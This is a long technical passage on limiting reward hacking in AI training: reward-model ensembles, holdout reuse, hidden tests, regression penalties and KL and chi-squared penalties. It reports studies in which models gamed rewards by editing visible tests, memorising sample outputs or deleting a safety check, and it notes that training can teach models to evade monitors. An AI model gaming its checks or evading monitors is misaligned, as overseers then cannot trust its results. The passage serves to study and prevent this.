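A short calculation shows how much shared errors limit an ensemble. Suppose K models each make an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation c. The correlation is 0 if one model's error doesn't help predict the other's, and 1 if their errors always match.

1. The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus the covariances of all ordered pairs. There are K variances of σ² and K(K − 1) covariances of cσ².
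2. Dividing the sum by K, to get the average error, divides the variance by K². The result is [Kσ² + K(K − 1)cσ²] / K².
3. This simplifies to σ² × [c + (1 − c)/K].

As K grows, (1 − c)/K shrinks towards zero but c stays the same, so with a positive correlation, the variance of the average never falls below c times the variance of a single model. The table gives the remaining variance for σ² = 1.

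| Correlation c | 2 models | 5 models | 25 models | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.9 |

Two reward models with unrelated errors do as well as an unlimited number whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. At a correlation of 0.9, going from 5 models to 25 barely helps, which may partly explain why the fifth model added so little for Coste and colleagues.

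Gao and colleagues give a formula that turns this variance into lost performance. If the proxy score is the gold score plus unrelated noise, and both follow a normal distribution, each extra point of proxy score adds V/(V + N) points of gold score, where V is the variance of the gold score and N is the variance of the noise. If V and N are both 1, a single proxy model gains 0.5 points. Averaging five models raises the gain to 0.83 if their errors are unrelated, but only to 0.63 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. With that correlation, adding more models can't raise the gain above 0.67.

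Real ensembles probably do worse than this. Variance only measures how errors fluctuate around their average, so if every model overrates lists by one point, the ensemble does too, whatever the correlation. Optimisation also favours the answers with the largest remaining errors, and the errors that remain after averaging are mostly shared. Under the noise formula, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. It did fall in the experiments, so such noise can't be the only cause, and shared errors on unfamiliar answers are a good candidate for another.

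The 2026 scaling law leads to a similar conclusion. Aouad and colleagues proved their upper limit for any policy that learns from a given set of comparisons, however it uses them, so in their model no ensemble trained on that set can exceed the limit. The model leaves out what a network learned in pretraining, which is where Eisenstein and colleagues found their useful differences.

### Judges of different kinds

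Training reward models with different seeds produces slightly different copies of one kind of judge. Developers can instead combine judges that get their scores in different ways, and Wang and colleagues describe how the main kinds fail. A reward model trained on human preferences tends to overrate the tone and formatting that annotators liked. A language model used as a judge passes on its own blind spots and stylistic biases. An automatic check, such as a unit test, measures only the result it checks. A confident tone can't make a failing program pass its tests, so the errors of a preference model and a test suite should be only weakly related.

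Judges with different names can still be closely related, for example if developers build the preference model and the AI judge from the same pretrained network. Wang and colleagues also warn that the judges and the policy can develop the same blind spots when developers keep updating them together.

Disagreement also means something different when the scores measure different things. Copies of one reward model estimate the same quantity, so a wide spread suggests that at least one of them is wrong. But a test suite and a preference model can score a correct but curt answer differently while both are right, and a variance penalty would lower that answer's reward for no good reason. Developers therefore usually add such scores as separate terms, which again requires choosing weights, or set limits on each reward.

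Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, tried a combination of this kind on image generators. One reward, GenEval, checks whether an image contains the objects specified in the prompt, in the right number and colour. It doesn't measure the quality of the background, and when they trained on GenEval alone, the generator soon produced the correct objects in simplified scenes with little or no background. They then added HPS, a reward model trained on human preferences between images. The objects stayed correct, and the scenes became richer and more natural.

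Gaming began later and was milder with both rewards, but it came back when training went on long enough. The evidence is a set of example images and the researchers' description. They didn't measure when gaming began or how severe it was, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

They did measure what joint training cost. In a separate experiment they gave equal weight to GenEval, HPS and CLIP, a score for how well an image matches the text of its prompt. These are the results for the newer of their two image generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5, after 300 rounds of training:

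| Reward | Before training | Trained on this reward alone | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.201 | 0.976 | 0.924 |
| HPS | 0.175 | 0.364 | 0.313 |
| CLIP | 0.228 | 0.303 | 0.277 |

Every reward ended lower than when it was the only one used in training. When Liang and colleagues used GRPO instead of their own training method, the drop on GenEval was larger, from 0.962 to 0.771. They attribute the slower progress to partial conflicts between the rewards. But they also divided the prompts equally among the three rewards, so each had fewer prompts, which may explain part of the drop. Some of the points gained by training on GenEval alone came with missing backgrounds, so a lower score isn't purely a drawback.

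The way HPS fails by itself helps explain why gaming returned. Liang and colleagues report that training on human-preference rewards alone makes images converge on a few styles, colours and templates that the reward model favours. An image with the right objects in one of those styles would score well on both GenEval and HPS. Such images are probably harder to find than images that exploit GenEval alone, which would delay gaming without preventing it. A KL penalty slowed training, but the images showed similar shortcuts once the reward reached the same level. Liang and colleagues advise stopping training early.

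## Checking against held-out data

To stop training before performance falls, developers need a score that training hasn't inflated. They can get one from a holdout, a randomly chosen set of examples kept out of training. A model can learn to rely on coincidences in its training examples, such as a word that appears only in the easy ones. The holdout doesn't share these coincidences, so a model that relies on them does worse there.

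One holdout can check a great many models, provided that nobody uses its scores to decide which models to build. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, state the usual bound. If developers fix k models in advance and test them on n held-out examples, the probability that any score is off by more than ε is at most

2k × exp(−2ε²n)

With 4,000 examples, a million models and an ε of 5 percentage points, this is about 0.4%.

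The bound stops applying once the scores influence what the developers try next. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) gives the example of a company that tests changes to a system on an internal benchmark before releasing them. If the company keeps the changes that raise the score and drops the others, the system slowly adapts to the particular examples in the benchmark. The score can then keep rising after true performance has stopped improving.

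### Finding a pattern in random data

Hardt was describing a paper of the same name, in which Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) measured this effect on data with no real patterns. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random numbers (the variables) and a random label of 1 or −1. They used half of the examples for training and the rest as the holdout. No method can predict such labels with a true accuracy above 50%.

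They then simulated an analyst who builds a classifier, a program that predicts the label, in four steps:

1. Measure how strongly each variable correlates with the label, once on the training set and once on the holdout.
2. Drop every variable whose two correlations have opposite signs, or for which either one is weaker than 0.01.
3. Of the remaining variables, take the 500 with the strongest training correlations.
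4. Add these variables up, reversing the sign of those with a negative correlation, and predict 1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative.

This classifier scored over 63% on both the training set and the holdout. The analyst never trained on the holdout and used it only to discard variables that looked unreliable, which many people would consider good practice.

A short calculation reproduces the 63%. With 10,000 examples, chance correlations have a standard deviation of 0.01. About 32% of the variables therefore pass the strength check on the training set, and about 16% of those also pass on the holdout with the same sign, which leaves about 500. Their holdout correlations average about 0.015 in the expected direction, because step 2 removed the variables that were weak or pointed the other way. These 500 correlations add up to about 7.6, while the total has a standard deviation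 of √500, or about 22.4. The total is therefore shifted towards the right label by 0.34 standard deviations, so it is right 63% of the time.

Cross-validation, which averages results over several ways of splitting the data, wouldn't have helped. As Dwork and colleagues point out, the analyst would still use the same data to choose the variables and to score the result.

### Thresholdout

Their solution is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which controls all access to the holdout. The analyst can do anything with the training set, but can only ask Thresholdout for the average of some quantity between 0 and 1, such as the share of examples that a model gets right. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), a longer paper by the same team, sets out the procedure:

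1. Choose a threshold, such as 0.04, and a budget, which is the number of times the algorithm may reveal a holdout score. Add a small random amount to the threshold.
2. For each question, stop if the budget has run out. Otherwise, compute the average on the training set and on the holdout.
3. Compare the difference between the two averages with the threshold, adding a fresh random amount to the threshold each time.
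4. If the difference is no larger than that, return the training average.
5. If it is larger, return the holdout average plus a little random noise, reduce the budget by one and draw a new random amount for the threshold in step 1.

Suppose a model scores 0.72 on the training set and 0.70 on the holdout. Thresholdout will probably return 0.72, and the analyst learns only that the holdout score is close to that. If the training score is 0.85 instead, the analyst gets a figure near 0.70 and uses up one unit of the budget.

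The random noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any member. The noise ensures that replacing one held-out example would barely change the probability of any answer. An analyst therefore learns almost nothing about individual examples and can't fit a model to their chance features.

However the analyst chooses the questions, Thresholdout guarantees that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen margin of the true average until the budget runs out. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, but the number of training scores that fail the check can grow only roughly as the square of that size.

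But the proof requires a very large holdout. For 1,000 questions, a budget of 10, a margin of 5 points and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 70 million examples. Dwork and colleagues say they don't intend the proof's settings for direct use. Their experiment used looser settings and a different kind of noise, and 10,000 held-out examples were enough.

When they repeated the experiment on random data with a threshold of 0.04, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting and gave a valid estimate of the classifier's accuracy, though it could be off by up to 4 points. The calculation above suggests how this worked. Chance correlations on the two sets usually differ by much less than 0.04, so Thresholdout returns the training value for nearly every variable, and the analyst in effect selects variables using the training set alone. The resulting classifier should score about 70% on the training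 set and 50% on the holdout, a difference far above the threshold, so Thresholdout reveals the holdout score.

The method also has to let the analyst find real patterns. In a second experiment, 20 of the 10,000 variables had a weak but real link to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

### The Ladder

Machine learning competitions have the same problem, because entrants see a holdout score after each submission. Blum and Hardt describe an entrant who submits lists of random answers to yes-or-no questions, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. With 1,000 lists and 4,000 questions, the combined list would score about 61% on those questions and 50% on any others.

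Blum and Hardt's Ladder mechanism shows an entrant a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best. Random submissions rarely set records (about seven or eight times in 1,000 tries, even with no margin), so they reveal little about the held-out data. When Blum and Hardt reran a real competition with 1,785 submissions using the Ladder, the rankings hardly changed, so the restriction does little harm to honest entrants.

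They suggest this explains why reusing a holdout sometimes does little harm. People who check only whether their latest model clearly beats their previous best are in effect following the Ladder. The protection weakens with more participants, though. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant holds. The same probably applies to a company where many teams test against one benchmark and share what they learn.

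### Hidden tests for code

For a coding assistant, the holdout is a set of hidden tests. Zhao and colleagues, whose benchmark includes the lookup-table compiler, withheld scores on the hidden tests from both the agents and the search procedures around them. The benchmark has 30 tasks, with an average of 59 visible and 93 hidden tests each. As in the database task, the visible tests check features one at a time and the hidden tests check them in combination.

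Claude Code passed nearly all the visible tests, but its pass rate on the hidden ones was 43 to 48 percentage points lower, depending on the search procedure. The agents' visible scores were almost equal, but their hidden scores differed. The hidden scores also showed that the visible tests were least trustworthy on tasks with long reference solutions. The largest gap was 21 points when the reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines of code and 100 points when it had more than 25,000.

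Some of this gap probably comes from the difficulty of the task rather than from gaming, because combining features is harder than building them separately. Weaker models had larger gaps, which fits this explanation but also fits Zhao and colleagues' view that weaker models rely more on narrow shortcuts. A correct program can pass both suites, since every task comes with a reference solution that does.

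More searching didn't close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases became worse. The effect of the search procedure depended on the agent. Keeping the program with the best visible score gave Codex its largest gap, but OpenCode did better on the hidden tests with that procedure than with one that explored several branches. A developer could use these results to choose a procedure for each agent, though each round of choices would make the hidden scores a little less reliable.

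Hidden tests are good at catching crude shortcuts. *X-Coder* (2026), a paper on a competitive programming model, examined 700 of the model's answers and found shortcuts in 60, mostly memorised sample outputs. Of these, 59 failed every hidden test, and the other also contained a correct general solution.

### Moving a check into the reward

Developers who find a large gap can add the hidden tests to the reward. Known exploits then earn less reward, but the tests no longer give independent evidence because the model is trained on them.

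In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) added one check to the reward and kept others out of it. They trained the language model Qwen3-8B on programming problems using GRPO. In one setting, the model could edit the visible tests as well as its own program. A monitor estimated from the model's internal activity whether it was taking a shortcut as it wrote, and the reward included a penalty based on this estimate. With strong penalties, the share of passing solutions that relied on cheating fell from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the model still produced honest, correct solutions.

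A low score from the monitor would have been weak evidence of honesty by itself, because earlier work found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to evade a monitor. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this, so they kept 12 hidden test cases per problem for labelling and evaluation, and tracked whether the monitor still recognised shortcuts as the model changed. The monitor remained accurate in their runs.

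The separation was incomplete because the monitor was trained on labels based on the hidden tests and an AI judge. A policy that trains against the monitor can therefore learn some of the flaws that the tests and judge miss, even without access to the hidden tests. Jiang and colleagues tested the monitor on new problems, which shows whether it generalises but doesn't remove errors in the labels.

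In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) repeatedly retrain an auditor against a model that searches for exploits, then freeze the auditor and use it to reduce suspicious rewards. An auditor used this way is part of the reward, so its outputs can't serve as independent proof that gaming has stopped.

A simple compromise is to divide the held-out data. Kaggle, which hosts competitions, uses one part of the test set for the public leaderboard and the rest for the final ranking. In the competition that Blum and Hardt reran, the leaderboard part had 3,600 examples and the final ranking part had 8,400. Developers can likewise use some hidden tests for everyday decisions and run the others once, before release.

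Dividing a small test set makes the pass rate measured on each part less precise. If a program passes half of 93 independent tests, the standard error of its pass rate is about 5.2 points. Moving half of those tests into the reward raises the standard error on the rest to about 7.4 points. Writing new tests avoids this loss of precision, but it takes work each time the old ones stop being a reliable check.

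### Flaws that both measures share

Even a fresh holdout can't reveal a flaw it shares with the training measure. Suppose an engineer writes visible and hidden tests for a program that sorts customer names, and none of the names contains an accented letter. A program that crashes on "Zoë" can pass every test, leaving no gap between the visible and hidden pass rates. Thresholdout wouldn't help, because its guarantee covers new examples from the same source, scored in the same way. Its estimate of the pass rate would be accurate for those examples but misleading for customer names in general.

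The hidden tests of Zhao and colleagues deliberately add no requirements beyond those in the specification and the visible tests, which makes the comparison fair to the agent. If the specification doesn't mention security, however, an insecure program can pass both suites. Learned scores have the same problem when reward models share errors.

Both suites can also share wrong expected answers, which can reward incorrect programs. *X-Coder* reports an error rate of 5.27% per test in its training data. In GRPO, such an error changes the advantages if it favours a particular wrong solution, but not if it lowers every answer's score equally. Hidden tests with the same error would also favour that wrong solution.

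Developers are more likely to find such flaws with a different kind of check, such as a human reviewer or a test suite that someone else writes from the users' original request. Jiang and colleagues ran hidden tests on the finished programs and also had an AI judge read the programs. When the model couldn't edit the tests, they recorded 150 attempts that took a shortcut and still passed all the hidden tests.

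## Penalising the loss of earlier abilities

Hidden tests for a new task reveal little about the tasks a model could already do. A coding assistant might pass every test for a new feature and still get worse at explaining code, without any change in its scores. A regression penalty is meant to prevent such losses.

### InstructGPT

OpenAI ran into this problem with InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. It started from GPT-3, which had learned to continue internet text and often just continued the prompt when people asked it for something. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained the model on answers written by people, then trained a reward model on people's rankings of answers, and finally used PPO to train InstructGPT to write answers that the reward model scored higher. People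 preferred the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons.

When they trained without any protection beyond a KL penalty, scores on several public benchmarks fell below those of GPT-3. They called this loss an "alignment tax" and worried that it would give people a reason to prefer less aligned models. Their remedy was a third term in the objective:

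objective = E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))] + γ E[log π(z)]

Here E stands for an average, x is a customer's prompt, y is the policy's answer, and z is a piece of text from GPT-3's original training data. π is the policy being trained, and π₀ is the model after it learned from the human-written answers. Training adjusts π to increase the value of the whole expression.

- The reward, r(x, y), is the reward model's score for the answer. A lead of one point means that people should prefer an answer about 73% of the time.
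- The KL penalty compares how likely the answer is under the new and the old policy. Averaged over the new policy's answers, the logarithm is the KL divergence. With β at 0.02, an answer that has become 100 times as likely costs 0.02 × 4.6, or about 0.09 points.
- The pretraining term is the log probability that the policy assigns to ordinary text. It falls if the model forgets how to predict such text. Its weight, γ, was 27.8.

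The pretraining term doubled the training time because Ouyang and colleagues used eight pieces of pretraining text for every answer in reinforcement learning.

The table gives scores for the largest models on four benchmarks, with a few solved examples in each prompt. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a passage. SQuAD and DROP test whether it can answer questions about a passage, and the DROP questions often require counting or arithmetic.

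| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Reward and KL penalty | With pretraining term |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SQuAD | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Performance recovered fully on HellaSwag and SQuAD, and mostly on DROP and translation. The results were worse without solved examples in the prompt. The model scored 59.9 on SQuAD, against 64.3 for GPT-3, and only 15.2 on DROP, against 27.5. Most of the loss on DROP probably happened before reinforcement learning began, because a model trained on the human-written answers alone scored 15.8.

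Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether they could simply raise the weight of the KL penalty, β, instead of adding the pretraining term. They used a model with 1.3 billion parameters and the original GPT-3 as the reference. Even at a β of 2, which is 100 times its usual value, scores on SQuAD and DROP didn't recover fully, and the reward fell sharply. With the usual β and a pretraining weight γ of 20 or more, scores on both benchmarks recovered with a much smaller drop in reward.

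The likely reason is that the terms use different samples. The KL penalty depends only on answers to customers' prompts, and few customers ask questions like those in DROP. A policy can therefore stay close to the old one on customers' prompts and still change on other kinds of text. The pretraining term uses text on a far wider range of subjects. Even so, it stopped preventing losses when Ouyang and colleagues trained the small model for twice as long. The model's scores on SQuAD and DROP started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below them.

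GPT-3 dates from 2020, so these figures are better evidence of how the loss terms work than of how much a current model would forget. Some later developers have also let the trained model move further from the earlier one. DeepSeek-AI, for example, regularly updated the reference policy when training DeepSeek-R1.

### Keeping old faults

A loss term that preserves what a model learned earlier also preserves its mistakes. InstructGPT's results on TruthfulQA suggest that this happened. The benchmark's questions invite popular misconceptions, such as the belief that coughing can stop a heart attack. In one version of the test, the prompt included sample answers, a warning against common myths and an instruction to reply "I have no comment" when in doubt. The largest GPT-3 gave answers that were both true and informative 24.2% of the time. Training with the reward and the KL penalty raised this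 to 58.8%, but adding the pretraining term lowered it to 31.5%.

The drop was smaller without the warning and the instruction, from 75.2% to 68.9%. At 1.3 billion parameters, the drop was large with either prompt. Text from the internet contains the myths that TruthfulQA asks about, so rewarding a model for predicting such text probably brings some of them back into its answers. Ouyang and colleagues found that the pretraining term had little effect on which answers people preferred, so developers who looked only at those preferences would have missed the drop.

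### Counting negative flips

Benchmark averages can also hide regressions on single examples. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) give the example of photo software whose new version makes mistakes on old photos that the previous version got right. They call each such mistake a negative flip. The negative flip rate is the share of all test examples that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

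Suppose an update raises accuracy from 80% to 82%, and 5% of inputs flip from right to wrong. For 1,000 inputs, the counts are:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 750 | 50 | 800 |
| Old model wrong | 70 | 130 | 200 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

The gain of 20 correct answers is the difference between 70 corrections and 50 new mistakes. One in 16 of the answers users could rely on is now wrong. If the two models made their mistakes independently, the flip rate would be 0.80 × 0.18, or 14.4%, so the actual rate of 5% is already much lower.

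Flips occur even between equally accurate models. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the test images. If half of these disagreements are negative flips, replacing one classifier with the other causes new errors on about 5% of the images without improving accuracy.

Their remedy, called focal distillation, adds a penalty to the usual classification loss:

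loss = classification loss + [α + β × (1 if the old model was right, otherwise 0)] × D

D measures the distance between the two models' outputs for an image. In the version that usually worked best, it is half the sum of the squared differences between their raw scores for each class. Suppose the old model gives "cat" a score of 2 and "dog" a score of 0, and the new model gives both a score of 1. The differences are −1 and 1, so D is 1. With α at 1 and β at 5 (this β is unrelated to the one in InstructGPT's objective), the penalty is 6 if the image shows a cat and 1 if it shows a dog. The penalty therefore pushes the new model to copy the old one's correct answers more strongly than its mistakes.

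Setting α to 0, so that the new model copied only the correct answers, barely helped. With β at 1, this reduced flips from 6.4% to 5.3%, while copying everything equally reduced them to 3.9%. Yan and colleagues suggest that the new model has to be trained on the old one's behaviour on all examples to learn it. Weighting the correct answers too heavily, with β at 20, raised flips to 6.9%, more than without any penalty, and lowered accuracy by about three points.

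The table shows three kinds of update on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The old model's accuracy was about 70% in the first two and 65% in the third.

| Update | Penalty | New accuracy | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| same design, trained again | none | 69.7% | 6.4% |
| | focal distillation | 69.5% | 2.4% |
| larger network | none | 74.2% | 4.9% |
| | focal distillation | 73.5% | 2.9% |
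| larger network, more data | none | 76.2% | 3.6% |
| | focal distillation | 72.1% | 2.4% |

In the first update, the penalty removed almost two thirds of the negative flips with hardly any loss of accuracy. The trade-off was much worse in the third update. The new model's accuracy equals the old model's accuracy plus corrections minus negative flips, so the new model corrected about 15.1% of the images without the penalty and only about 10.2% with it. The penalty prevented mistakes on about 1% of images but blocked corrections on nearly 5%. The better the new model is, the more its answers should differ from the old model's, and the penalty also discourages these useful differences.

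Yan and colleagues avoided this trade-off by replacing both the old and the new model with ensembles of 16 networks, which reduced flips in the first kind of update to 1.7% and raised accuracy to 74%. Averaging the networks' outputs cancels many of the accidental differences between training runs, which cause flips without improving anything. Running 16 networks takes too much computation for most products, but *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that averaging the parameters of several new models into one reduces flips as much as an ensemble does, without the extra computation at run time.

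### Tests that must keep passing

For code, existing tests make negative flips easy to count. In SWE-bench, a benchmark in which language models repair reported bugs in real software projects, a patch succeeds only if it makes the failing tests for the bug pass and does not break any tests that passed before.

An average pass rate would be much more lenient than SWE-bench's condition. Suppose a project has 200 passing tests and 3 that fail because of a bug. One patch fixes all three but breaks an old feature and its test. Another fixes two and breaks nothing. Both patches fail SWE-bench's condition, yet both pass 202 of the 203 tests, or 99.5%, compared with 98.5% for doing nothing. A model trained on the average would learn to accept one broken feature for every two repairs, or an even higher proportion of broken features.

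The condition gives little guidance as a training reward, though. Both patches earn 0, the same as an empty patch, so the model learns nothing from a GRPO group made up of such attempts. Developers could instead give 1 point for each repaired test and subtract 5 for each broken one. The first patch then scores −2, the second 2 and the empty patch 0, and the model can learn from these differences. However, developers must choose the size of the penalty, and the model can still offset the penalty for a broken feature by repairing enough tests.

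The old tests protect only the features they cover. If nobody has written a test for exporting a file, an assistant can break the export function without penalty. Developers should also run their own copies of the old tests so that the assistant cannot weaken them. Some old tests contain mistakes. If a test checks that a price of 2.50 rounds to 2, but according to the bug report it should round to 3, the correct patch will fail the test. Someone has to review such conflicts, or the condition will preserve the bug.

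### When reward errors have heavy tails

KL penalties have a different weakness when a reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy reward as the true value of an answer plus an error. It examines the case where the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Extreme errors are still rare under such a distribution, but much more common than under a normal distribution.

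They prove that a policy can then earn an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the reference is arbitrarily small. The construction works as follows:

1. Pick a very high score t. The reference policy produces answers that score above t with some tiny probability q.
2. Raise the probability of those answers to c/t, where c is the desired gain, and leave the relative probabilities of all other answers unchanged.
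3. The average reward rises by at least about c, since answers worth more than t now appear in a share c/t of cases.
4. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) × log(c/(tq)). For a heavy-tailed reward, this goes to zero as t grows.

The table compares a heavy tail, where q = 1/t³, with an exponential tail, where q = e^(−t). The gain c is 10 points in every case.

| Score t | New probability of scoring above t | KL, heavy tail | KL, exponential tail |
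|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, a policy that behaves normally in all but one of 100,000 answers can get the whole gain with almost no KL divergence. Its true value hardly changes, because nearly all of its answers are the same as before. Raising the KL coefficient doesn't prevent this, since a higher t makes the divergence smaller still. With an exponential tail, the same gain requires a KL divergence of at least about 7.6, which is reached by shifting probability gradually towards higher scores.

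Kwa and colleagues also show that the best policy's true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that the true value and the error are independent and light-tailed, and that the true value has no upper limit.

Their experiments suggest the reward models they tested were light-tailed. They scored tens of thousands of random or model-written texts with two open reward models and saw no clear sign of a heavy tail. They then searched for text that one of the models, Starling, would overrate. The best text they found scored 2.24, compared with about 0.33 for ordinary answers, but it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by about 0.02 points. They could search only a small fraction of possible texts, so worse errors may exist.

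If these results are typical, heavy tails don't explain why the gold score fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the errors there depended on true quality. An answer that a reward model greatly overrates may have features that people dislike, such as padding, in which case the favourable result doesn't apply.

The theorem shows that harmful policies with a low KL divergence exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely both keep growing. They are more worried about methods that adjust the penalty's weight to hold the divergence at a fixed target, a simple case of the constraint-based weights in the next section. Once the reward is very high, a policy held at a fixed divergence can raise it most easily by making rare exploits more extreme and letting the quality of its other answers fall back.

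A reward with an upper limit rules out this failure. The fraction of tests passed, for example, can never exceed 1. But capping a reward can distort it when extreme outcomes matter. The reward for an agent that trades stocks needs to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

Dai and colleagues also object that a KL penalty doesn't account for where the reward model is reliable. A weak penalty lets the policy reach answers that the reward model can't score reliably, while a strong one keeps the policy near its starting point and away from better answers that the reward model could score well. They argue that this makes it hard to find a suitable strength.

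### Penalising changes in behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues, who proposed the definition of hackability based on correlation, developed a different penalty that compares occupancy measures, which record how often a policy reaches each situation and what it does there. The usual KL penalty compares the choices two policies make at each step, which can understate how much they differ. For example, a coding agent might behave normally for 200 steps except for one command that deletes a safety check. Averaged over the steps, its choices have barely changed, but it spends the rest of the task in situations that the old policy almost never reached.

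The proof by Kwa and colleagues also applies to KL divergence between occupancy measures, so changing what the penalty compares doesn't solve the problem of heavy tails. Laidlaw and colleagues' method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), uses the chi-squared divergence instead. This is the sum of P²/Q over all situations and actions, minus 1, where P and Q are the occupancy measures of the new policy and the reference policy. Dividing by Q penalises large increases in behaviour that is very rare under the reference policy heavily.

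In the heavy-tailed example, the square root of the chi-squared divergence rises from about 316 when t is 1,000 to about 10,000 when t is 1,000,000, while the KL divergence falls towards zero. In general, no policy can raise a reward's average by more than this square root times the reward's standard deviation under the reference. This bound requires the standard deviation to be finite, which excludes the heaviest tails.

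ORPO still trusts one proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead consider every possible true reward that has a given correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy. They train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of these. The solution is a formula for the gain over the reference that the policy can guarantee:

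guaranteed gain = r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

Here g is the gain in proxy reward and χ² is the chi-squared divergence. Both gains are in standard deviations of the respective reward under the reference policy. The formula follows from splitting the true reward into two parts:

1. One part moves with the proxy. When the proxy rises by g, this part rises by r × g.
2. The other part, with weight √(1 − r²), is uncorrelated with the proxy under the reference policy. The designers know nothing else about it, so they have to assume that it falls as far as it can.
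3. How far it can fall depends on how much the policy has changed. The total change is χ², of which g² went into raising the proxy. The square root of the rest is the largest possible fall.

Suppose r is 0.8, so √(1 − r²) is 0.6. A policy with a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 2 has a guaranteed gain of 0.8 − 0.6 × 1, or 0.2. If further training doubles the proxy gain to 2 but raises χ² to 13, the guaranteed gain falls to 1.6 − 0.6 × 3, or −0.2. The designers can then no longer rule out that the policy is worse than the one they started with. Liu and colleagues' method would prefer the earlier policy.

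They compared it with ORPO in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin treatment and tomato watering, and on a language model trained with a reward model. Their policies had better worst-case rewards and were competitive on the true reward. The first result is unsurprising, since they trained for worst-case reward. A fairer comparison, in the traffic and pandemic simulations, used 1,000 randomly chosen reward functions at each of several correlations. Their main method gave higher and steadier average rewards than ORPO across most of the range. On the language model, an ensemble of reward models improved the true reward only slightly over the reference policy.

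Part of the advantage came from estimating more accurately how far the occupancy measure had moved. Both methods use a second neural network for this estimate, and the original ORPO trained it so little that it failed to recognise some situations that the reference policy never reached. When Liu and colleagues trained this network for longer, ORPO also became more robust.

The guarantee has two conditions that designers can't easily check. First, the policy must do nothing that the reference policy never does, because a correlation measured under the reference policy gives no information about behaviour outside it. Liu and colleagues left runs that broke this condition out of the reported rewards and listed how often they occurred. Second, designers need a value for r, although they can't observe the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values in each environment and kept the one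 with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin treatment.

A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. This excludes many implausible worst cases and shows which features a policy is most likely to sacrifice. But its advantage shrank when the true reward included a feature outside the known ones. In the pandemic simulation, for example, the proxy covered infections and the strictness of restrictions, while the true reward also included political cost.

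## Capping each reward with self-adjusting weights

Developers can also limit gaming by raising each proxy only as far as it helps. With one reward, they can do this by stopping training early. With several, raising one reward may start to do harm while another still has room to improve, so no single stopping time suits them all. For reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) instead sets a limit for each reward and adjusts the rewards' weights during training to hold each reward at its limit.

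### Proxy points

They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue everyday conversations. The model received a snippet of a conversation between people and wrote the next line. Two rewards compared this line with the one in the transcript:

- METEOR measures how well the words, synonyms and phrasing of the two lines match.
- The intent reward is 1 if a classifier puts both lines in the same category, such as asking a question or giving information, and 0 otherwise.

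Human ratings were too expensive, so the evaluation score combined six other automatic metrics, three for overlap with the transcript and three for the diversity of the model's language. Moskovitz and colleagues rescaled each metric to run from 0 to 1, averaged each group of three, and then averaged the two results. They chose metrics that would eventually fall as the two rewards rose, and did not try to imitate human judgement. The experiment therefore tests whether a method can keep the rewards near the known point where this score peaks, not whether people would prefer the resulting conversations.

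When they trained on either reward alone, without a KL penalty, the evaluation score rose at first, then fell as the reward kept increasing. They call the reward's value when the evaluation score peaks its proxy point.

Measuring each proxy point in a separate run gives the wrong answer if the rewards are correlated. Suppose the evaluation score is 10 − (a − 2)² − (b − 2)², where a and b are two rewards, so the best value of each is 2. Both start at 0, and training on either one alone raises the other half as fast. When training on a alone brings a to 2, b is only 1 and the score is 9. Raising a further moves it past its best value but brings b closer to 2, so the score keeps rising until it peaks at 9.2, when a is 2.4. A separate run on b would also peak at 2.4, and a policy with both rewards at 2.4 would score 9.68 instead of 10.

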